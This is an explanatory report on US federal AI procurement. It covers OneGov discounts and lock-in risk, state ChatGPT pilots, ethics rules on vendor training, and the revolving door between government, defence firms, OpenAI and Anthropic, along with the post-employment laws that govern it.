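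Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the low prices hide the cost of relying on a supplier. As the first agreements neared their end, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported Tillipman's argument that staff learn one tool, their agency rebuilds its work around it, leaving becomes expensive, and then the price goes up.

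Product training makes the first step likely, since an Academy guide for Army mechanics teaches them to use ChatGPT and not Claude. But agencies can use more than one tool. Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*, reported that OPM has four and that more than 70% of its staff use large language models. Individual employees could still settle on a favourite, so OPM may be freer to switch than many of its employees.

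Successful training is supposed to make the product part of an agency's everyday work, and OpenAI's enablement lead will help agencies do this. If a benefits office builds its appeals process around ChatGPT, it may handle appeals faster, but it will also have more to rebuild if it stops using ChatGPT. The office can't easily gain that speed without becoming somewhat dependent on the product.

It is much less certain how hard it would be to leave. Tillipman thinks the problem is habit, because most people would rather keep the tool they have than go to the trouble of switching. In Tillipman's view, the deals don't necessarily cause technical lock-in, where an agency can't move its data or software to another product.

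As a rough example, suppose 5,000 employees each need ten hours to get used to a different tool, and an hour of their time costs the agency $60. Switching would then cost $3 million. At $30 of usage a month, the agency would pay OpenAI about $2 million over the 27 months, so switching wouldn't pay for itself in that period even if the rival were free. If employees needed only two hours each, switching would cost $600,000, and a rival would have to be about 30% cheaper to make up for it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of what employees learn carries over to another product.

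The Pentagon's break with Anthropic offers limited evidence. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, noted that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That suggests the military couldn't replace Claude immediately. But few commanders would want to change any important software in the middle of an operation, so the episode doesn't help much in judging whether an ordinary agency could leave a vendor over a year or two.

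The last step has partly happened. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, August 2026). Weeks later OpenAI replaced its $1 price with usage-based pricing, and Anthropic followed in October. A Google reseller told agencies on its website that they would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price once the promotion ended.

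The price of $1 for a whole agency was bound to rise, so an increase alone doesn't show that OpenAI is exploiting its customers. A price higher than agencies could have negotiated had they never taken the $1 offer would be more worrying. Federal purchasing rules describe this risk when suppliers sell below cost to win a customer. Tillipman expects agencies to have lost their bargaining power by the time they renew. The 2026 agreement is at best a partial test of that prediction, because OpenAI is still competing for new government users and still offering a large discount.

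### Reasons the risk may be smaller

Agencies can choose from several suppliers. In late November 2026, GSA listed Claude at a 40% discount until January 2029, Gemini for 47 cents per agency until February 2027, and xAI's Grok and Perplexity's search assistant for even less until March. An agency that disliked OpenAI's price could try any of the last three almost for free. The discounts alone don't show which supplier is cheapest, because list prices differ and the models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

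Competition probably helps most before staff have formed habits. It would also help later if an agency kept a second tool in regular use, because some employees would already know that tool. OPM's four tools could give it a better negotiating position than an agency with only one, though having four may look wasteful.

Many skills also transfer between products. Someone who has learned to give ChatGPT clear instructions and check its answers can do the same with Gemini. Saved projects, custom tools and connections to an agency's files are harder to move. Tillipman joked about weeping if forced to destroy a Claude account with projects in it, a complaint more about losing stored work than about learning a new product. General AI literacy courses mostly teach transferable skills, so they leave an agency freer to switch products than product-specific courses do.

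Finally, agencies can test a product before they depend on it. GSA recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results, and it sells access to its own evaluation service, USAi. The new agreements have no minimum spend, so an agency can stop without a penalty. This works well for an agency that starts small, but it is a weaker answer to the $1 offers. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders that gave about 3.4 million people access to AI, and a trial on that scale creates the habits Tillipman is worried about.

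Taking the tools away might not stop staff from using them either. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved. Staff who lost ChatGPT at work might switch to a personal account, where the agency would have less control over its data.

Tillipman proposes agreeing on the terms for leaving and renewing before staff become dependent. GSA now has a reasonable chance to do this because it will have OpenAI's usage data and a scheduled review about 15 months before the agreement ends. OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts also expire at about the same time, so GSA could ask both to compete for the same users.

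### What Pennsylvania learned from its pilot

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT helps government workers comes from Pennsylvania, which gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies over a year. According to the state's report, *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), 48% of the employees had never used ChatGPT before, and 85% had a positive experience. Employees said they saved an average of 95 minutes a day.

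The 95 minutes saved is about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has 'real promise'* (2025) explained that the figure came from exit surveys, in which participants also reported using ChatGPT for around 35 minutes a day. If the 95 minutes already accounts for that time, they did in 35 minutes work that would otherwise have taken over two hours. This is possible for some writing tasks, but people aren't very good at estimating how long work would have taken without a tool they like.

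Pennsylvania says it collected feedback every two weeks, interviewed users and held live demonstrations, with help from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. These methods can show how people use ChatGPT and where they get stuck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that employees mostly used it to draft emails and other writing. The Digital Government Hub's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* lists barriers they met, including worries about inaccurate answers, too little time to learn and a steep learning curve.

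But the pilot can't show how much time ChatGPT would save a typical employee. The participants volunteered, and the state noted that they didn't represent its whole workforce. Only 136 of them gave direct feedback. If the reported average came from those 136 and the others saved nothing, the average for all participants would be about 74 minutes. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because nobody can check the estimates against how long similar work took other people.

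The pilot could have been worthwhile even if the estimate was far too high. Pennsylvania paid $108,000 for licences, training and support (Spotlight PA, 2025), or about $617 per participant. If an hour of an employee's time costs $40, each participant had to save only about 15 hours over the year, or four minutes per working day, to cover this. This assumes that they used the time well and that ChatGPT's mistakes didn't waste more time than the tool saved.

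A similar 12-week pilot in North Carolina produced a lower estimate. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports average savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more a day, based on surveys before and after the pilot. Again, 85% of participants had a positive experience. The difference in time saved could come from the participants' work or the survey questions, and is a good reason not to apply Pennsylvania's 95 minutes to other workplaces.

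OpenAI nevertheless used both pilots to promote its $1 offer. It told federal agencies that Pennsylvania's employees "saved" about 95 minutes a day, without mentioning that they were volunteers estimating their own savings. Its 2026 announcement gave newer examples, such as Georgia's revenue department cutting the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. These examples show that AI can make a big difference to particular tasks, but OpenAI chose them, and an agency would also want to know about the tasks that went badly.

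Neither pilot shows whether vendor training works better than other training. Everyone in Pennsylvania's pilot got the product and support together. An agency could test this by giving all its offices the same tool and randomly assigning each office to OpenAI's course, a general course or no course. It could then compare how quickly and accurately the offices handle the same kinds of cases.

### When free training is a gift

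Federal ethics rules can stop an official from accepting a free class. eCFR's *§ 2635.203 Definitions*, which covers executive branch employees, defines a gift as anything with monetary value, including "gifts of training". Employees generally can't accept gifts from a "prohibited source", which includes any company that does business with their agency or wants to. OpenAI and Anthropic would be prohibited sources at most of the agencies they hope to train.

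The definition of a gift excludes anything the government pays for or anything "secured by the Government under Government contract", so if an agency's OneGov order for ChatGPT includes training, its employees can attend. Employees can also take free courses that are open to the public or to all government employees, and most of the Academy's online material should qualify.

Promotional training for a selected group of officials has no such general exclusion. An older version of the Office of Government Ethics regulation used the term "vendor promotional training" for training meant to promote a company's products. That definition excluded training that a contractor gave to help staff use a product it already supplied under a contract. The current definitions don't include the term. If a contractor now offers a class that its contract doesn't mention, the agency has to decide whether the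 class was secured under the contract or is a gift from the company.

Suppose OpenAI invites 12 Commerce Department employees to a free half-day class at the Workshop that no department contract covers. A similar class would cost a member of the public $300. Under the eCFR's *§ 2635.204 Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, employees can accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from the same source, so the class exceeds the limit. They can't pay $280 and accept the remaining $20 as a gift, but they can pay the full $300.

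Another exception covers "widely attended gatherings". The event must draw a large number of people with a range of views, and the agency must give written approval. A class for 12 officials from one department wouldn't qualify. The department could include the class in a contract, or accept it on the employees' behalf if a statute allows the department to take such gifts. If OpenAI offered the same class free to the public, the class wouldn't count as a gift. Employees can accept unsolicited educational materials worth up to $100 a year from one source, so a printed guide would usually be allowed.

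These rules mainly guard against personal favours to officials. They don't require training to be balanced, so an agency can contract for a one-sided course that its employees couldn't have accepted as a gift.

### Different rules for House staff

The House of Representatives has looser rules on training that promotes a product. Its members and staff can accept free training "in the interest of the House". The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says this is typically training from a vendor on how to use its product. In one example, a company that supplies software for managing constituents' letters holds a session to promote the product and help "current and potential clients". House staff can attend and eat the boxed lunch. They don't need a contract with the company first, so OpenAI could invite House offices that haven't bought ChatGPT to a class on using it.

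The committee generally doesn't apply this exception to sessions where an outside organisation wants to influence policy, and staff can't accept meals at briefings on issues before Congress. They also can't accept meals at presentations by organisations that employ registered lobbyists, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do. It isn't obvious how that restriction applies to lunch at a class that only teaches people to use ChatGPT, so a careful aide would ask the committee first. Staff can accept coffee and pastries at a group event.

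Other gifts are harder for the companies to give. The House Ethics Committee's *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2026) allows many gifts worth less than $50, but not from an organisation that employs a federal lobbyist. OpenAI employs federal lobbyists, so it couldn't use that exception to give an aide a month of a paid ChatGPT plan. House staff must also never ask for a gift.

House aides would need the committee's written approval to travel to a company's headquarters in San Francisco, and would have to request it at least 30 days ahead. Because the companies employ lobbyists, official activities on the trip could last only one day. Aides can visit a Washington office as often as they like without these restrictions, so training them there is much easier. The Senate has its own gift rules.

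The hardest case for a House aide is a class that changes subject. For example, an OpenAI employee might spend an hour teaching aides to summarise bills with ChatGPT, then use a pending bill on AI audits as the example and criticise it. The class would then have gone from product training to a briefing on an issue before Congress, which may also be a lobbying contact. Aides could stay and listen, but they shouldn't accept lunch.

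## Who moves between defence and AI companies

Joseph Larson, who runs OpenAI's business with government, used to help run the Pentagon's AI programmes. Other people at OpenAI and Anthropic have come from the military, the Defense Department or the White House, and some technology executives have gone into government. This movement of people between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates is called the revolving door.

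People disagree about what a company gains by hiring a former official. At a 2023 hearing, one speaker said that someone who had just left the Pentagon had the "best possible chance of turning former friendships into dollar signs", according to a Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. The speaker acknowledged that defenders say companies hire these people for their expertise. A company could want both contacts and expertise from the same person, and the mix probably varies a lot between hires.

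### Four kinds of move

People often use "revolving door" loosely for four different things:

- Someone leaves government for an AI company. They may bring friendships and a detailed knowledge of how their agency works. Critics also worry about what happens earlier, since an official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it.
- Someone leaves a defence firm for an AI company. They know how to sell to the Pentagon, but they learned it as a seller.
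- Someone leaves a company for government, where they may have power over their old employer, its rivals or its whole industry.
- Someone works for a company and serves the government at the same time, for example as a reserve officer or a member of an advisory board.

Moving from a defence firm to an AI company is an ordinary job change rather than a revolving door in the strict sense, because neither job carries public authority. Suppose OpenAI hires an engineer who has spent ten years at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and has never worked for the government. Both companies sell to the Pentagon, and the engineer may know which of its offices buy software and how long they take to decide, but has never had the power to choose its suppliers.

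An engineer's move from Anduril to an AI company is a revolving-door case if they once held public office, because they would still have the contacts and knowledge from that office after a few years at Anduril. Someone's last job therefore doesn't reliably show whether their move is a revolving-door case.

### Joseph Larson's career

Larson has made every kind of move on the list except one directly from government to a frontier AI developer. He began as an antitrust and bankruptcy lawyer at Sidley Austin. He later worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes him as Palantir's former head of AI policy and strategy, while Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* calls him a former deployment strategist there. He may have held both jobs.

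Larson is also a Marine Corps reservist. The Potomac Officers Club lists him as deputy chief of Project Maven from 2016 to 2019. Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to build AI into its intelligence work, and its early software analysed video and images to monitor the Islamic State group, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Before returning to government as a civilian, he also worked for Tulco Labs, a private equity firm, and for Anduril, where he led strategy for systems that help the armed services share information and manage battles.

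In 2021 Larson became the head of Project Maven, on loan from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In June 2022 he became the Pentagon's first deputy chief digital and artificial intelligence officer for algorithmic warfare. There he oversaw work on autonomy and machine learning, including the creation of the department's generative AI group, Task Force Lima. In 2024 he returned to Anduril as senior vice president and chief of staff. By July 2025 OpenAI was hiring him to lead its work with government.

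Larson joined OpenAI from a defence firm, about a year after he left a senior Pentagon post that dealt with the same kind of technology OpenAI sells.

The Pentagon office where Larson had been a deputy awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025. He had left the year before, so he could not have awarded it as an official, and the news that OpenAI was hiring him came a month after the award. These accounts contain no allegation that he broke any rule. His experience would still have been useful to OpenAI in carrying out the contract and seeking others, because he knew how the office worked.

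Lobbying reports don't reliably show careers like Larson's. According to CSIS, he was a member of the Senior Executive Service, which doesn't by itself make someone a covered official. Unless he was one for another reason, a company could have pitched its software to him without making a lobbying contact, and OpenAI wouldn't have to disclose his former post if it later registered him as a lobbyist.

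Larson still has a government role as a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve, where he is an intelligence officer with a training programme in Quantico, Virginia. In July 2026 he became lead independent director of Arkenstone Defense, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director*. Arkenstone, a Californian company, helps commercial firms meet the requirements for selling to the US government, including those on personnel security and accreditation. A week before appointing Larson, it made Jason Rathje, the founding director of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, its executive chairman.

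The Arkenstone seat is a second company role for Larson, though not a second public one. An independent director normally doesn't work for the company or have major business ties to it, and ExecutiveBiz mentions no dealings between Arkenstone and OpenAI. Larson said too many people underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier. Both companies presumably wanted him because he has seen this process as a buyer and a seller.

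### From government to OpenAI

Dan Driscoll stepped down as Army secretary in September 2026, after 18 months in the job. On November 2 OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that while in government Driscoll had promoted low-cost drones, cut red tape for the contractors developing them and pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of having it custom-built.

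OpenAI sells commercial software, so it could benefit from that last policy, but so could many other companies. Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that the hire continued a trend of OpenAI recruiting significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government. Lee also thought the hire could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, though this doesn't establish that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while he was in office.

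OpenAI says Driscoll will advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on America's allies. He will also help the company's teams understand what national security institutions need. His contacts at the top of the Pentagon may be less useful than his old rank suggests, because he left after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation.

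Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, after leaving government earlier that year. The Washington Times (2025) described him as a facilitator of collaboration between spies and AI makers. But a director mainly oversees the company's management, and a board seat involves much less daily contact with customers than Larson's job. Nakasone's old post matters more to OpenAI now than when he held it, because the June 2026 order gave the NSA's director a role in the review of new models.

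Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker both worked in the Biden administration and are now at OpenAI. Mulligan, who was a principal deputy assistant secretary of defense dealing with special operations, leads the company's national security partnerships with the government. Baker, who served in the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, works on national security policy. These details come from *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch.

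Former officials also help explain the government to the company's own staff. The Information reported that when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon worried some employees during the Anthropic dispute, Mulligan tried to calm them, along with Altman and Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff who has worked on AI safety. Having worked at the Pentagon, Mulligan could tell colleagues how the department was likely to read a contract. But Mulligan was also responsible for the partnership, which might have given sceptical employees a reason to doubt the explanation.

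### From government to Anthropic

James Baker ran the Defense Department's Office of Net Assessment, often called the Pentagon's think tank, from 2015 to 2025. The office studies how long-term trends, including new technology, affect national security. The department closed it in March 2025 and brought back a smaller version that October. Baker then joined Anthropic as a "strategist-in-residence" to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*.

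Anthropic was in the middle of a six-month withdrawal from federal service, ordered by Trump, when it announced that it had hired Baker. That would have been an odd time to recruit him mainly to win contracts. He told Washington Technology that he had come to work on whether present institutions could survive the changes AI would bring, a question his old office might also have studied. Hiring him could still help Anthropic rebuild its standing with defence officials, but it seems more likely that the company wanted his expertise.

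Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee moved to Anthropic from the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House and is separate from the Pentagon. Chhabra testified for the company in the Senate in 2025.

Joel Meyer's job has more to do with customers. He heads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. He previously held several senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up the department's first AI task force.

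### Expertise or contacts?

Contacts alone don't explain well why the companies hired so many people from the Biden administration. Most of the political appointees these people had worked with also lost their jobs in January 2025. Some of the career staff they knew will have stayed, and can have a lot of influence over a contract or the details of a rule. But a company that mainly wanted access to the people in charge in 2025 and 2026 would have hired Republicans.

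The Revolving Door Project thinks the companies are also looking ahead to the next Democratic administration, when their new employees might return to power. It wants that administration to keep those employees out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. A reasonable argument for this is that an official who has worked for OpenAI, and may want to work there again, has a personal reason not to upset the company. But a strict ban would exclude many of the Democrats who know the most about AI and government.

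Former officials' knowledge of government remains useful when the administration changes. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz joined OpenAI after working in the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which supports chip manufacturing. Dwyer had worked on its $39 billion investment portfolio. People who have run a large industrial subsidy would know how to frame OpenAI's own requests for public support, even if they no longer had contacts at the department.

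A former official can also be a liability. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House, now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures". In July 2026 a senior Trump official and a key adviser publicly attacked Ball's views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) said the attacks could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the administration.

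### From technology companies into government

Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, used to work for Anduril. His post is the Army's second-highest civilian job, and in the summer of 2026 he was deputy to a secretary who would soon leave for OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI systems and works for the Pentagon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave both men as examples of a revolving door between the Pentagon and defence technology companies. Kratsios works in the White House, so his case fits a broader definition that covers the whole government.

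One worry is that officials will favour their old employers. Another is that they will see problems as the industry does, even if they are honest and have sold all their shares. Kratsios worked on the AI Action Plan and the administration's National Policy Framework for AI, according to Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). Both documents promoted preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many AI companies want this, but so do officials who think 50 sets of state rules would be a mess, so Kratsios's career at Scale AI doesn't show why he supported it.

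Governments also have good reason to recruit people from industry. An agency that buys software may struggle to judge sellers' claims if none of its staff have built or sold software. Ethics rules can reduce the risk of favouritism by keeping new officials out of matters that involve their former employers or clients. On his first day back in office, Trump weakened one such protection by rescinding an order that required appointees to take an ethics pledge, the news organisation ProPublica reported.

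None of these officials came from OpenAI or Anthropic, though investors provide a looser connection. Scott Kupor, who now directs the Office of Personnel Management, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has backed OpenAI and xAI, according to Common Dreams.

### Serving a company and the government at once

In June 2025 the Army announced that four technology executives would become lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new reserve unit. They were Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, and Bob McGrew, who had worked for Palantir and OpenAI. The unit is meant to bring Silicon Valley expertise into the defence bureaucracy faster, according to Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025), and planning for it began before Trump's second term.

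The detachment lets the Army consult people who would probably never give up their careers for a full-time government job. But their employers sell to the military, or want to, so an officer could advise on a project that their own company hopes to work on, or learn something useful about a rival. The Defense Department awarded OpenAI its first big contract in the same month that Weil received his commission, but Axios reported no connection between the two. How worrying the arrangement is depends on which projects the officers advise on and when they have to step aside.

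OpenAI's link to the unit has also weakened. By July 2026 Weil had moved to Meta, and McGrew had left OpenAI before the Army commissioned him. The officers keep their ranks when they change jobs, so the unit, which began with one executive from each of three companies, now has two from Meta.

People can also advise the government while working in industry by joining an advisory board. David Sacks was a venture capitalist when he became the White House's AI adviser. He served as a special government employee, a status for temporary or part-time staff who may keep outside jobs. He left that role in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project found that 12 of the council's 13 members were executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

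The Pentagon has a similar panel, the Defense Policy Board. Its 15 members appointed in the summer of 2026 include the investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir's Theo Wold, and about half of the board works in the military industry, according to *Half the Members of Trump’s New Pentagon Policy Board Work in Military* (Cleveland-Stout, 2026). Board members advise and don't sign contracts, so they have less direct power than Obadal, but they can reach senior officials without a lobbyist.

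Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, sits on a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned vessels, and the commission plans to examine whether the Navy should use more unmanned systems. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* treats this as a potential conflict of interest but doesn't report that Vieson broke any rule.

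### How many people have moved

The Revolving Door Project reported in August 2026 that more than 100 former senior Biden officials had joined the AI industry. OpenAI had the most, with 22, followed by Anthropic with 14, Meta with nine and Palantir with three.

For *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and were now employees or directors of AI companies. It judged seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It defined the AI industry broadly, including chipmakers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. The four companies above account for 48 people, so roughly half of those on the list work elsewhere.

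The numbers are probably too low. The tracker had 98 names when it started on August 3 and more than 100 nine days later, and someone whose biography isn't online would be hard to find. The tracker also can't show how unusual the AI industry's hiring is, because the group didn't count how many senior Biden officials went to banks, law firms or universities. Thousands of people had to find work when the administration ended, just as AI companies were growing quickly. The group accepts that some career officials may have been forced out, but points out that they could have found jobs outside AI.

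OpenAI's 22 people came from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments as well as the Pentagon and the White House, so the figure doesn't count only people from defence. Still, 22 is a lot for a company whose whole Washington team had about 30 people in mid-2025, even if some of the 22 work in other cities.

*The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covers lawmakers who served on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees between 2015 and 2025, and the committees' top staff. It counts 31 who went on to work for military contractors or lobby for them. According to Responsible Statecraft, 21 were lawmakers and 10 were senior staff members.

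Some of the 31 joined newer technology firms. Former representative Mike Gallagher is an executive at Palantir, and Christian Brose, once the Republican staff director of the Senate committee, is Anduril's chief strategy officer. Mecklin called the project "anything but comprehensive" because it leaves out everyone who moved from the Pentagon, the armed services, or the State and Energy departments. It would therefore not include Larson, Driscoll or Nakasone.

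For comparison, Senator Warren's office (2023) reported that Boeing had hired 85 former government officials, 77 of whom were registered lobbyists. The speaker at the 2023 Senate hearing cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the 14 largest defence contractors employed 1,700 former senior Pentagon officials, or about 120 each on average.

| Source | Former jobs | New employers | People |
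|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving Door Project, 2026 | Senior posts in the Biden administration | AI companies, investors, consultancies and lobby groups | More than 100 |
| Mecklin, 2026 | Members and top staff of the two Armed Services Committees | Military contractors and firms that lobby for them | 31 |
| Senator Warren's office, 2023 | Government officials | Boeing | 85 |
| Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, 2023 | Senior civilian and military posts in the Pentagon | The 14 largest defence contractors | 1,700 |

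The rows can't be added or ranked, because they count different people over different periods. But they suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic still employ far fewer former officials than the old defence contractors. The contractors are much larger and have been hiring from the Pentagon for decades, so the AI companies may not employ fewer relative to their size.

### The missing count of Trump officials

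No equivalent count seems to exist for Republicans. The Revolving Door Project's tracker for the Trump administration profiles influential people, including executives such as Altman who have never joined the government, and isn't meant to count everyone who has moved. ProPublica has published financial disclosures for more than 1,500 Trump appointees, which show their ties to industry but don't include a total for ties to AI.

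All of Biden's appointees have had to leave, while most of Trump's are still in office, so a 2026 count of departures would include more Democrats even if AI companies had no preference. Driscoll and Ball show that OpenAI hires from the Trump administration too. For now, counting people who joined the government from AI companies and their investors would probably be more informative about the Republican side. That count would need to use the Biden tracker's definition of the AI industry, since Sacks and Kupor would be included only if the definition covers venture capital.

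## What the rules on former officials allow and what their contacts are worth

Federal law generally lets a former official such as Dan Driscoll go straight to work for a company that sells to the government. It mostly limits what they can do for the company, especially whom they can contact.

### Limits on contacting the government

The main limits are in section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the title that deals with crimes. Someone who breaks them can go to prison for up to a year, or five years if they did it willfully. The limits apply when a former executive branch official contacts the government on behalf of someone else, such as a new employer, and means to influence a decision. Three of them matter most here:

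- The permanent limit covers every former employee, however junior. If they worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit, they can never represent anyone else before the government on that matter.
- The two-year limit covers matters of the same kind that were pending under the employee's official responsibility during their last year in government, even if they never worked on them.
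- The one-year limit applies to senior officials. They may not contact their former department to seek official action for someone else on any subject, including one that came up after they left. This is a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which a former official has to stay away from the old agency. Cabinet secretaries have a longer and broader one, of two years.

The words "specific parties" leave out a lot of policy work. Picking OpenAI for a contract involves a specific party, but deciding that the Army should buy more commercial software does not, even though that decision might be worth far more to OpenAI than one contract.

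Section 207 also lets former officials do most work behind the scenes. They can tell colleagues whom to call and what to say, except on some subjects, such as trade negotiations. An agency can approve communications that only supply scientific or technological information. A former official might be able to use that exception to explain how a model works, but not to ask the agency to buy it.

The Congressional Research Service report *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012) explained that officials who handle purchasing face extra limits. Someone who personally decided to award a company a contract worth more than $10 million generally can't accept pay from that company for a year. This is one of the few rules that can bar a former official from taking a job altogether.

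### Extra limits for senior defence officials

In December 2017 Congress added a lobbying ban for senior people leaving the Defense Department, in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. Generals and admirals with three or four stars, and civilians of equivalent rank, may not lobby on Defense Department matters for two years after they leave. For those with one or two stars and their civilian equivalents, the ban lasts one year.

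Inside Political Law (2018), a legal blog, called the change "obscure, and quite significant". Congress took the ban's key terms, "lobbying contacts" and "lobbying activities", from the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so the ban also applies to lobbying covered officials outside the Pentagon. For instance, a retired general can't lobby White House staff about a Pentagon programme. The law firm Wiley's alert *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now* (2018) said the ban prohibits more activities, and contact with more officials, than the one-year limit in section 207.

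It is narrower in that most career civil servants are not covered officials. Once the one-year limit has expired, a former four-star general could call a career contracting officer about a new contract but could not call a one-star general about it.

Section 1045 is less clear about how far former officials can help colleagues to lobby. Inside Political Law took the ban to include behind-the-scenes work, which would cover research for a colleague's meeting with a Pentagon appointee. But one can also read the section as covering only dealings with officials, which would exclude a memo that never leaves the company. The Pentagon issued its own instruction on the ban in 2020, and its ethics lawyers seem to allow more background work than the law firms expected in 2018. A former official would be wise to get the ethics lawyers' advice in writing.

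Companies have some reason to check that the people they hire obey these rules. Since 2011, firms bidding for Pentagon contracts have had to state that their former defence officials comply with several post-employment laws. *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, a 2021 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Pentagon consider adding the newer lobbying bans to its contracting rules. The Pentagon took up the recommendation in a Federal Register notice (2022). A false statement in a bid could put the contract at risk, which might worry a company more than the chance that one of its employees would be prosecuted.

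### Rules for officials still in office

Section 208 of the same title covers conflicts of interest among current officials. They may not work on a particular matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company they are negotiating with about a job. An official who starts talking to Anthropic about a job therefore has to stop working on Anthropic's contracts, even if the talks don't lead to an offer.

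The rule doesn't cover an official who only hopes for a job, and a criminal law about an official's hopes would be very hard to write. Someone who plans to approach OpenAI in the spring can still work on its contract over the winter, as long as neither side has raised the subject of a job.

Section 208 also does little about past employers, because an appointee who has left a company and sold all its shares usually has no financial interest in it. Separate ethics regulations generally keep officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, but an agency can make exceptions. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) gives the example of James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive who became secretary of the Air Force. Roche had the final say in the competition to build the F-35 fighter, and the winning team had Northrop as a main partner. The example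 shows how large a decision an official can make about a former employer, though not that Roche favoured Northrop's team.

Presidents can hold their appointees to stricter rules than those in the statutes. The White House's *Executive Order 13989* (2021) set an ethics pledge for every Biden appointee. According to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025), the order banned gifts from lobbyists and lengthened the cooling-off period. It also barred former officials for a year from "shadow lobbying", which means advising people who lobby rather than lobbying themselves. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and did not replace it that day.

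The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) traces such pledges from Bill Clinton through Barack Obama and Trump's first term to Biden. A president can create or cancel one by executive order. Sections 207, 208 and 1045 stayed in force after January 2025 because only Congress can repeal them.

### A secretary who joins an AI company

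Suppose the civilian head of one of the armed services leaves on September 15, 2026, and on November 2 joins an AI company that already sells software to the Pentagon. Driscoll's move had similar timing, but the calls and contracts in this example are invented.

The former secretary wants to call the old department to suggest that it buy more of the company's software, but doing so before September 2027 would break the one-year limit in section 207. Because the post was so senior, the limit covers everyone in the Defense Department, including the other services, however junior. A call to congratulate an old friend on a promotion is fine if it doesn't turn into a sales pitch.

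In the second year the former secretary can call career staff about new business. But section 1045 still bars the former secretary from lobbying generals and political appointees, the people a former secretary probably knows best.

Advising colleagues is much easier. Under section 207 the former secretary can explain on the first day which office controls a budget, what its head cares about and how to word the request. A colleague then makes the call. The colleague shouldn't pass on the former secretary's personal recommendation, because a message can count as the former secretary's own if they intend the official to recognise that it comes from them. Section 1045 might prohibit some of this help if the purpose is to prepare a colleague to lobby a covered official. The Biden pledge's ban on shadow lobbying was aimed at much the same conduct, but it no longer applies to anyone taking office.

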